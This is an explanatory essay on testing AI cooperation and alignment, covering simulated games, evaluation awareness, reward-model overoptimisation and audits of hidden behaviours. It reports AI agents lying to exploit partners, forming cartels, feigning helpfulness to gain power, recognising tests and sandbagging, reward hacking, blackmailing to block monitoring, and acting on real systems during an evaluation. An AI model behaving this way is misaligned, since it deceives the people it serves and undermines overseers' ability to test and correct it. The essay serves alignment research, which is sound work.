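To get cooperation without exploitation, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called *Advantage Alignment*. An action's *advantage* is how much better the rest of the game goes for a player after that action than it would on average. Plain training makes an action more or less likely according to the player's own advantage, *A¹ₜ*. Advantage Alignment uses this weight instead:

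$$w_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t.$$

Here *A²ₜ* is the partner's advantage, *γ* discounts distant rounds and *β* sets the strength of the new term. The sum in brackets measures how well the game has gone for the player so far. The method reinforces actions that benefit the partner if the game has gone well, and actions that hurt the partner if it has gone badly.

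Suppose giving up some coins has an advantage of −1 for the player and 3 for its partner, with no discounting and *β* = 1. If the player's earlier advantages add up to 2, the weight is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and sharing becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, the weight is −1 − 2 × 3 = −7, and sharing becomes less likely. The bracket acts like a ρ whose sign depends on how the partner has behaved.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. In Split No-Comm, they got about 86% of the benefit of full cooperation, but a single greedy move by the partner could make them greedy for the rest of the game. In Trust-and-Split, they shared with partners who shared and almost always refused to share with greedy ones. In six of the eight training runs, the models learned to maximise the joint reward in this game.

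The researchers then trained new agents to exploit fixed opponents. In a single run, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, after roughly 150 training steps. It sometimes lied about which hand beats which, and GPT-5 nano accepted the lie. New agents trained against the Advantage Alignment models learned to cooperate instead, because no other strategy earned a higher reward, but the researchers ran this test only with the six successful models.

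These models cooperate because they have learned that cooperating with partners who reciprocate earns more points. This is useful between agents with different owners, but an assistant shouldn't treat its principal this way. A principal who makes a damaging mistake could look just like a greedy partner, and a model trained this way might withdraw its help or retaliate. The games also give models little to learn about a partner's goal. Every player is trying to score points, and the only thing hidden in Trust-and-Split is how much a coin is worth to each player.

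### Paying models to be moral

Another approach changes the reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma with a moral reward alongside the game's own. According to *MoralReason* (2025), their rewards drew on utilitarian and rule-based ethics. A simple utilitarian reward would be the players' total score. In the version of the game Piche and colleagues used, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3, but the total falls from 6 to 5, so cooperating would earn the higher utilitarian reward.

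Models without such training can be unreliable when morality and reward conflict. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) cites a study by Backmann and colleagues in which no model consistently acted morally in such situations, though those models are more than a year old. Moral rewards might help, but a model could learn only which move earns them in one particular game. *MoralReason* objects that Tennant and colleagues tested their models on games too similar to the training games to rule this out.

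*Pedagogical Games*, presented in 2026, tests whether what a model learns in games transfers more widely. The researchers used moral rewards to train a language model on purely numerical games with no moral language. The model then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments, but only when it had trained on repeated *public goods games* and the difficulty of the environment suited its ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not transfer.

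In a standard public goods game, each of *n* players starts with *e* points and pays *cᵢ* of them into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by *m* and shared equally, so player *i* ends up with

$$r_i = e - c_i + \frac{m}{n}\sum_j c_j.$$

With four players and a multiplier of 2, each point contributed returns half a point to every player. The contributor loses half a point, but the group gains 1. A player trying to maximize only its own points would contribute nothing, while one rewarded for the group's total would contribute everything.

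The two kinds of game may transfer differently because they teach different rules. With a single partner, a model can do well by treating the partner as the partner treats it, but that rule doesn't cover strangers who haven't acted yet. In a game with a common pot, a contribution benefits everybody, whatever they did before. If the model learns to benefit others in general, it could also do so in situations where nobody tracks its behavior. This explanation is a guess, and comparing the two kinds of game with the same number of players would be one way to test it.

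The model was not rewarded for moral behaviour in the new environments, so the result is stronger evidence of a changed disposition than cooperation in the training game would be. But 35% is the largest reduction, not a typical one. Causing less harm is also different from helping. In *ColorGrid*, the followers that learned to collect nothing avoided every wrong block but did not help their leader. A test of whether a model had begun to serve others' goals would have to count the times it helped as well as the times it did harm.

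### Can one cooperative agent change a group?

Zheng, Hsing and colleagues asked in *Alignment Propagation* (2026) whether one trained model can make untrained ones cooperate. A retitled version, *You Only Align Once* (2026), describes the experiments more fully. Their main test is the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team's members speak in turn and then vote to cooperate (Black) or defect (Red). Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by three, five and ten in three of the rounds, which makes defecting more tempting.

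The "seed" agent, Qwen3-14B, learned by imitating a stronger model, Kimi-K2, rather than by playing for points. The researchers had Kimi-K2 play 10,000 games and argue for cooperation. They kept the examples in which it cooperated and appealed to everyone's welfare whatever the other side did, and removed those in which it reasoned about retaliation. Because this filter excludes tit-for-tat, the seed may be easier to exploit than the Advantage Alignment models. A team that cooperates in the last round while the other defects loses 60 points.

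One seed among four untrained teammates raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2% in scenarios it had not been trained on. With five seeds the rate was 95.6%, but that group had no untrained teammates to influence.

The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which the *team* chose to cooperate, so it includes the seed's own vote. If each untrained member independently votes to cooperate 36% of the time, a team of five reaches the three votes it needs in about 25% of rounds. Replacing one of them with a member who always votes to cooperate means the team needs only two votes from the other four. The rate then rises to about 45%, even though those four are no more likely to vote to cooperate than before.

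Hsing and colleagues' counts of changed votes are better evidence of persuasion. With one seed on the team, untrained members switched from defecting to cooperating 61 times and from cooperating to defecting 28 times. When the seed was muted, meaning it could state its vote but give no reasons, the cooperation rate was 38%, so its arguments seem to matter. However, the rate was only 50% with three muted seeds, even though three is a majority on a team of five. If the rate counts only the seeds' own team, the muted seeds must often have voted to defect. Muting would then have changed the seeds' behaviour as well as what their teammates heard.

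In another comparison, one seed trained on unrelated reasoning problems raised cooperation from about 25% to 41%, but adding more such seeds did not raise it further. Some of the cooperative seed's effect may therefore have little to do with what it was trained to say.

The paper reports results from Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents have to trade sugar and spice to survive. Trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades and untrained ones 21.6%, even though both had instructions to exploit others. This shows that the training transferred to a very different game, but it doesn't show that cooperation spreads to untrained agents, because every agent in the first group was trained. When agents met in pairs, untrained agents completed 34.8% of trades with each other in populations with no trained agents and 38.2% in populations where half the agents were trained.

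Arguments can spread defection too. When researchers trained a seed model to argue for defection and put it among untrained Llama models, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

The seed can do all of this without finding out what anyone wants, because the payoffs are known. Its skill is changing what its teammates choose to do. An assistant with the same skill might talk its principal out of a goal instead of helping to achieve it. Cooperation between the teams also isn't always good for others, and Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that a cooperative norm can be harmful.

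### Scoring a good teammate

An agent that improves a group's results might be valued for its teamwork without anyone training it to persuade. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a set of games meant to measure this. Softmax, which calls itself an independent research lab, draws teams at random from a population of agents and looks for those whose teams do better than others. A simple version of such a measure would be

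$$\Delta_i = \bar S_{\text{with } i} - \bar S_{\text{without } i},$$

where the two terms are the average scores of teams that include agent *i* and teams that don't. Because the teams are random, an agent can't owe its result to one well-matched partner, as a pair of agents trained together in Overcooked can.

In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents gather resources and defend a colony on an asteroid. They can communicate only by moving and by showing symbols such as a heart. According to Softmax, they must infer their teammates' goals and make their own intentions easy to read in order to succeed.

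An agent that gathers resources quickly and ignores everyone else could raise its teams' scores, so *Δ* would reflect individual skill as well as teamwork. Teammates also share one goal, as in AdA's cooperative tasks, so they need to infer each other's plans but not each other's goals. A high score therefore can't show that an agent would help a teammate with a different goal.

Softmax says it wants later games to involve people and to require agents to develop shared goals, which would come closer to testing this. Nobody appears to have published independent results from the League. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* now promotes competitive leagues for people and their coding agents instead.

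## How could a simulated world test whether an agent is aligned?

In Softmax's games, teammates share one goal, so an agent never has to choose between its own interests and a teammate's. Three proposals from online discussions of AI alignment would use simulated worlds to put agents in more revealing situations, but nobody appears to have carried out any of them in full.

### Strangers, temptation and betrayal

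The 2020 proposal for training a planner and a worker also includes a test in which developers would put an AI in new simulated worlds with AIs it had never met and see whether they cooperated. The proposer would count cooperation as evidence of safety, especially if some of the AIs followed others' commands. Cooperation between agents with very different training would be particularly informative.

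Experiments on zero-shot coordination already work roughly like this, but in a game such as Overcooked, an agent gives up nothing by cooperating with a stranger because both want to deliver soup. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when sellers form a cartel at their customers' expense. A better test would include someone the agents could harm by cooperating.

The 2022 proposal to train agents to promote others' values or empowerment includes a more demanding test. Agents would live in a simulated society where their interests diverge from those of others, and hidden judges would score their behaviour. At the end, each agent would have to choose between gaining power and doing what is good for everyone else.

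Choices like this could provide an estimate of ρ, the weight an agent gives to another's reward. If taking power gains the agent *G* and costs the others *L*, the agent should refuse when

$$\rho L > G, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \rho > \frac{G}{L}.$$

Suppose *L* is always 10, and the agent refuses when *G* is 2 or 5 but accepts when it is 8. Its ρ is then between 0.5 and 0.8. A single choice at the end of the test would give only one limit on ρ, so the testers would learn more from a series of choices with different stakes. They would also need to know how much the agent values power, which is difficult if training has given it a goal they did not intend.

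The proposer accepts that an aligned agent might take over the simulated world to stop unaligned agents from doing so, in which case the test is what it does afterwards. One reviewer thought that a small village would reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but that seeing how an agent treats outsiders would require a larger population. The reviewer also worried that an agent might be less ambitious in a world with few apparent resources than it would be in ours.

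The third proposal, Stuart Armstrong's project plan *AI learns betrayal and how to avoid it*, would use XLand itself. Agents would learn to communicate and cooperate, then to mislead and betray each other. Researchers would then look for ways to motivate the agents to avoid betrayal, and test whether these still worked when some agents were much more powerful or knowledgeable than others.

The plan distinguishes *open betrayal*, which the other players notice, from *hidden betrayal*, which they don't. An agent may avoid open betrayal only because the victim could retaliate or stop trusting it, so avoiding hidden betrayal is closer to a moral value.

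A commenter on the plan discusses capture the cube, a game in which only one player can score at a time. Players with completely opposed goals have no agreement to betray, but the commenter suggests one might arise if they play repeatedly and a quick win earns more than a slow one, because they may then learn to take turns winning.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quick win is worth 0.9, a win after a long fight is worth 0.3, and each player wins half the fights. An agreement to take turns winning earns each player 0.45 per round on average, while fighting earns 0.15. A player who starts a fight when it is the other's turn to win gains an average of 0.15 in that round, but loses an average of 0.30 in each later round if the players keep fighting. Self-interest is therefore enough to sustain the agreement until the last round, when there is no future cooperation to lose. An agent's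 behavior in that round, or when its partner cannot tell who broke the agreement, would show whether it keeps agreements that no longer benefit it.

### How much the principal gains

For an assistant with a principal, designers can measure help directly, because the simulated world records when the principal's goal is met. One measure is the share of the principal's achievable reward that it obtains with the agent present, minus the share it obtains with the agent absent:

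$$H = \frac{J_{\text{present}}}{J_{\text{max}}} - \frac{J_{\text{absent}}}{J_{\text{max}}}.$$

Each *J* is the principal's average reward per episode, and *J*-max is what the principal would earn with ideal help. *H* is positive if the agent helps and negative if it does harm. *H* excludes anything the agent achieves for itself, unlike the comparison of teams with and without a given member.

Suppose an XLand principal's goal is to have a sphere on a grey floor. With ideal help, this takes 150 of the episode's 900 steps, so the principal can earn at most 750. Alone, it earns 300, or 40% of the maximum. If it earns 600 with the agent present, its share rises to 80%, and *H* is 0.40.

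The next table compares three invented agents in three situations. For simplicity, the principal always earns 300 alone and 750 with ideal help. Each cell gives the principal's reward with the agent present, followed by *H*.

| Agent | Goal from training | New goal | New goal, and helping costs the agent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves its principal | 600 (+0.40) | 570 (+0.36) | 540 (+0.32) |
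| Repeats what worked in training | 600 (+0.40) | 300 (0) | 300 (0) |
| Helps only when it costs nothing | 600 (+0.40) | 570 (+0.36) | 150 (−0.20) |

A test with familiar goals cannot distinguish these agents. Averaging *H* over all three situations would also be misleading, because the third agent averages 0.19 and the second only 0.13, although the third sometimes harms its principal and the second never does. Testers should therefore report the lowest result as well as the average.

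Averages also hide rare betrayals. If an agent betrays its principal in 1% of episodes, with an *H* of −0.20 in those episodes and 0.40 in the rest, its average is still 0.394. A test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of including no betrayals. With 500 episodes, the chance is below 1%, and simulated worlds make it practical to run that many.

The designers will rarely know the principal's maximum reward, but they could estimate it by training an assistant that is told the principal's goal. To measure the principal's reward without the agent, they should replace the agent with a motionless player, because a random one might disrupt the principal's work.

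The measure can also reward an assistant that keeps tagging its principal and does the job itself. Changing the principal's goal halfway through the episode would expose this, because an assistant that kept tagging its principal could not discover the new goal.

### Misbehaviour without understanding

According to the 2020 proposal, many existing safety tests have a weakness. An agent can misbehave on purpose only if it has some grasp of what others think and want, and can foresee the results of its own behaviour. An agent without these abilities may do something that the designers have labelled "betrayal" without understanding it as betrayal. This may have been true of XLand's agents when they tagged anyone holding a relevant object, including partners that might have been helping them.

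Researchers could test whether an agent exploits its partner's trust by varying only what the partner expects. Suppose the agent can grab a cube while its partner is away. If it does so 60% of the time whether or not the two have been taking turns, the history of turn-taking doesn't affect its choice. If it grabs the cube mainly when its partner is relying on them to keep taking turns, it may be exploiting the partner's trust.

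Language models already have the concept of betrayal, so they are better subjects for such tests. *So Long Sucker*, a report on an experiment from January 2026, describes four models playing a game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. A player must eventually betray its allies to win. Over 162 games, win rates depended heavily on game length. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of short games but only 10% of long ones, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9% of short games and 90% of long ones.

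A test limited to short games would have been very misleading about which model was better at this. But the rules require betrayal, so winning is no more evidence of bad character than a successful bluff in poker. An alignment test would need a game in which an agent could betray its partner but could also do well by keeping its word.

Harm that an agent does without understanding still matters, and *H* would record it. But the cause matters too, because an agent that gets in its principal's way through clumsiness may improve as it becomes more capable, while one that does so deliberately may become more dangerous.

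### Removing betrayal without explaining it

The commenter on Armstrong's plan sees three ways to stop agents from betraying each other in capture the cube. Researchers could change the game's physics or starting position, change the rewards, or alter the learning algorithm so it no longer finds the treacherous strategy. The commenter argues that machine-learning researchers would consider all three close to cheating and dismiss the result as trivial and specific to one problem.

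Another of the commenter's examples shows how a change in reward can remove a conflict without changing the agents' attitudes to each other. Two players share a barren planet, and one earns reward for making paperclips, the other for making staples. Instead of the number of items, each player's reward is that number raised to the power 0.1, so additional items soon add very little. Suppose there is enough metal for 100 items, and that each player has an equal chance of winning all of it in a fight. The expected rewards are

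$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{sharing equally:}\quad & 50^{0.1} \approx 1.48,\\
\text{fighting:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100^{0.1} \approx 0.79.
\end{aligned}
$$

With an ordinary reward of 1 per item, either choice would be worth 50. The new reward makes sharing the much better choice, but each player still gives the other's reward a weight ρ of zero. If the designers restored the ordinary reward, the players would lose their reason to share. The commenter adds that worlds much simpler than XLand would be enough to study such questions, and that game theorists may already have answered some of them.

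Armstrong's plan aims to make agents avoid anything that is clearly a betrayal or close to one, instead of switching to the nearest trick that nobody has ruled out. To test this, researchers could change the rewards during training, then restore them and count how often the agents betray each other. The commenter similarly suggests training agents only on collaborative games, then observing them in competitive ones.

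Changing one part of training can also help explain a behaviour. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic's Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training that made the models resistant to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

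This is fairly good evidence about what caused the behaviour in that market, but it does not show whether the training made the models more willing to cheat in general or only taught them a strategy for running a business. Testing both versions of the model in a very different world would help answer that.

### Agents that only look helpful

When developers repeatedly use a test to choose between agents, the test becomes a form of training, and it may favour agents that merely look helpful. *Multi-agent safety*, a companion essay to the 2020 proposal, describes a hypothetical agent that learned to amass resources in a simulated world and then has to act as a company's chief executive. Further training might remove its old goal, or the agent might conclude that it can gain more resources in the long run by obeying until it has more power. It would look like a good executive in both cases.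 The essay considers the second outcome more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas removing the goal would mean undoing a long period of training.

Comments on the essay describe cruder failures. If a program tests obedience to the command "jump" by measuring time off the ground, agents may learn to leap from cliffs. Other agents may obey only because disobedience would get them killed, and may stop obeying once they leave the simulation.

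Repeating a test may not help. Suppose developers start with 1,000 agents, of which 100 want to help, 100 want only to look helpful and 800 want neither. In an ordinary test, the first two groups pass 90% of the time and the third passes 5% of the time. In a hidden test, where the agents believe nobody is watching, those that want only to look helpful pass 30% of the time.

| Agents remaining | Want to help | Want to look helpful | Want neither | Share that want to help |
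|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 800 | 10% |
| After one ordinary test | 90 | 90 | 40 | 41% |
| After two ordinary tests | 81 | 81 | 2 | 49% |
| After one hidden test | 90 | 30 | 40 | 56% |
| After two hidden tests | 81 | 9 | 2 | 88% |

Repeating the ordinary test will not raise the share of agents that want to help above half, because agents that don't want to help pass equally often. The hidden test works better, but only while the agents believe nobody is watching. If developers used hidden tests to select agents over many generations, the survivors might be those that had learned to recognise such tests. Developers should therefore keep some tests purely for measurement.

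### Agents that recognise a test

The 2022 proposal is meant to avoid this problem by keeping agents unaware that they are in a simulation or that developers exist. Their world would contain magic instead of computers, so that nothing in it would suggest a simulation. This might work for agents that grow up entirely in such a world, but language models learn about computers, simulations and AI tests during pretraining.

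*Evaluation awareness* is the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice.

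Developers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but models may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six open models they studied. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the probes' scores barely predicted which responses did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a developer's model mentions tests during evaluations and in real use, and it also cautions that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

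The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites another in which similar changes had little or no effect on open models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

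*SayDo* (2026) is closer to the proposals for simulated worlds because it tests language models on simulated robot tasks. On hazardous tasks, models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of episodes where they gave a single response and 6% of those where they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous task might both look like a test and make a model more careful. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, but it still poured the liquid it was asked to pour.

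If suspicion did cause the difference, test results would become less reliable as models became more suspicious. With DeepSeek's two rates, a model that suspected a test in 20% of episodes would act unsafely in 36% of all episodes, close to the 39% for a model that never suspected a test. A model that suspected a test in 90% of episodes would act unsafely in 25.5%, although it would be no safer in real use.

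A model can also look worse than it is if it suspects that its world is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes awareness of an evaluation, which may make a model behave better, from awareness of a simulation, which may make it behave worse because nothing seems to be at stake. In its tests, models often described the same services as real at one point in their reasoning and simulated at another.

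Such confusion is dangerous if a test is not fully sealed off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation acted on real systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident.

Answering the objection about understanding tends to make the objection about awareness harder to answer. Agents trained from scratch in simple worlds are unlikely to suspect a test but may not understand betrayal, while language models understand betrayal but often recognise tests. The 2022 proposal would need a simulated society rich enough to teach agents about promises and trust without using any human writing, and even its sympathetic reviewer doubted that developers would have enough computing power.

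With existing models, researchers could try to change what the model believes about its situation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals and may work less well on a model that learned to recognise tests without anyone training it to.

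Testers without such access could run the same task in several versions, some more obviously a test than others, and compare *H* across them. If an assistant had an *H* of 0.36 in the most obvious test and 0.10 in the most realistic version, the lower figure would better predict its behaviour in real use. Similar results in both would be reassuring, unless the assistant had recognised both as tests.

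An agent that knows it is being tested can pretend to be willing to help, but it cannot reliably fetch the right sphere for a principal whose goal it has not inferred. A high *H* across many hidden goals is therefore good evidence that the agent can infer goals, whatever it believes about the test. A low *H* is harder to interpret, because an agent that recognises a test could underperform on purpose.

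## How does this compare with testing systems trained on a reward model?

Agents in a simulated world can learn to help by fetching spheres for a principal, but developers trained the language models that people use as assistants on other kinds of reward. Many safety tests look for the failures those rewards cause, and they examine systems much closer to the ones in use than the simulated agents are.

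### From comparisons to a score

A reward model trained on people's choices between two answers gives each answer *y* a score *r(y)*. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of choices between two options, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The formula then predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training minimises −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. This loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. A choice of A moves the two scores slightly further apart, while a choice of B moves them closer together by a larger amount. If 73% of people choose A, these changes cancel out and the scores stay the same.

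Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, since adding 10 to every score would change none of its predictions. A score of 1.5 means that an answer is probably better than one with a score of 0.5, but both answers could still be bad. In XLand, by contrast, a reward of 1 means that the player's goal formula is true.

The formula is the same one that gave Red's chance of stepping towards the purple sphere, with the temperature set to 1. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes an adjustable noise term in the same place as the temperature. Reward models therefore also assume that people's mistakes are random. If people systematically prefer answers that sound confident, including wrong ones, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and no one can detect the error from the comparisons alone.

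When developers train the assistant on these scores, they add a safeguard. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, a copy of the starting model supplies a penalty for drifting too far from it. Training looks for the policy *π* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

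where *π₀* is the starting model and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* is 0 when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy comes to favour answers that the starting model rarely gave. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose a user asks about a book that doesn't exist. The starting model says it doesn't know the book 90% of the time and invents a plot 10% of the time, but the reward model scores the invented plot 1 point higher. The best policy then invents a plot 23% of the time when *λ* is 1, and 86% of the time when *λ* is 0.25. The penalty limits how far the policy can follow the reward model, equally whether the reward model is right or wrong.

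### Where rewards come from in 2026

Developers don't always need a reward model. In coding and mathematics they can often check answers automatically, for instance by running tests on a program. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from Xiaomi, describes test-based rewards for repairing software. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) discusses *rubrics*, lists of criteria for grading an answer. A language model can also judge answers and supply the reward directly.

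Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, examined versions of three open models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from successive stages of training. The share of answers with features such as headings and bullet points rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points during the stage that trained the models on people's or other models' preferences. It then stayed flat in the final stage, which used only automatically checked rewards. The developers of these models combined the two kinds of training, but these examples don't show how much of a commercial assistant's training in 2026 depends on a reward model.

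Automatic checks have loopholes too. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score from the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to reward. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, coding agents sometimes found a published fix for a bug and copied it instead of working out a repair. The developers had a separate agent search the training environments for such loopholes, and closed them until it found no more. During one training run of *Avalon-M1* (2026), another model trained by reinforcement learning, its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. One public environment had left the correct repair in the project's version history.

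### Testing against a "gold" reward

Training too hard against a reward model can make answers worse even as their scores rise, a problem known as *overoptimisation*. Measuring it requires knowing how good the answers really are, and asking people at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used this model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the *proxies*, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

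They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where *α* and *β* depend on the proxy and the method. Suppose, for best-of-*n* sampling, that *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2. The gold reward then climbs to 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and is back at 0 by *d* = 5. The proxy's own score goes on rising, so developers who watched only that score would not know when to stop.

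Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted preferences hardly better than chance. The KL penalty worked like stopping the training early: it limited the drift, but for a given amount of drift the answers were no better. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. *Chasing the Tail* makes the related point that a reward model's accuracy matters most among the best answers.

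Collecting more comparisons brings diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward they reached grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Multiplying the comparisons by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises that quantity by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost as well, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. They selected or reweighted answers from an existing model and did not train a new policy.

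Wang and colleagues did train policies, though small ones with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They measured how much of the gain in proxy score the gold reward failed to support:

$$\text{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_{\text{gold}}}{\Delta z_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1, half the apparent improvement is unsupported. By the end of training, this index was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the policy and the proxy. The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

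The two proxies came from different model families, Qwen and Llama, but had trained on preferences from the same pool, and both predicted held-out preferences with 79.8% accuracy. To see what the policies had learned to do, the researchers also asked each one about studies, towns and companies that don't exist, and separately asked it ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Proxy it trained against | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
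|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Policies trained against the Qwen proxy made things up, while those trained against the Llama proxy avoided answering, often by explaining how to look the answer up. A developer who compared the proxies only by their accuracy on held-out preferences could not have predicted this difference and would have had no reason to choose one over the other.

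The gold-reward design has the main advantage of a simulated world, because researchers decide in advance what counts as success and can check every answer against it. But the gold reward is itself a neural network with its own biases, whereas anyone can read an XLand goal formula. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want.

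### Looking for a behaviour that someone has hidden

Another type of test measures whether an auditor can discover what is wrong with a model without being told. Researchers first plant a behaviour in the model so that they can check the auditor's answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users and secret loyalty to a country, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models.

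The auditor was an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The most useful tool had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text rather than as a chat. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Adjusting the audited model's internal activations to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

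Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent found more than 80% of the behaviours taught through documents, but it helped much less with those taught through conversations. Success also depended on which behaviour was planted. Using conversation alone, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but deference to users in only 17. The low figure for deference is worrying for systems trained on people's approval, since people may well reward a model for agreeing with them.

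None of these models acquired its behaviour by exploiting a reward model, so *AuditBench* tests whether auditors can find existing behaviours but provides no evidence about how often reward models produce them. Ten guesses per audit is also generous, because an auditor of a real model would have to decide which of its suspicions to act on.

### When cheating at one task changes other behaviour

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that reward hacking, such as cheating on coding tests, can lead to much broader misbehaviour, including sabotage of safety research. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and described possible cheats in its instructions. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so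 almost every time.

The researchers then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the company to expand the AI's role. An AI auditor also tested the models in 101 other scenarios. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in training runs where they never learned to cheat.

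The increase largely disappeared when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were similar to those of models that had not. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach this attitude beforehand with about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking in a positive light. Afterwards the models spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but this did not reduce their misalignment once they had learned to cheat. They scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

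These experiments rewarded passing tests, so they show what can follow from a faulty automatic check, not a faulty reward model. The effect may also depend on the set-up. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, found little misalignment in open models on most of their evaluations, except the one about framing a colleague. Their results had wide margins of error.

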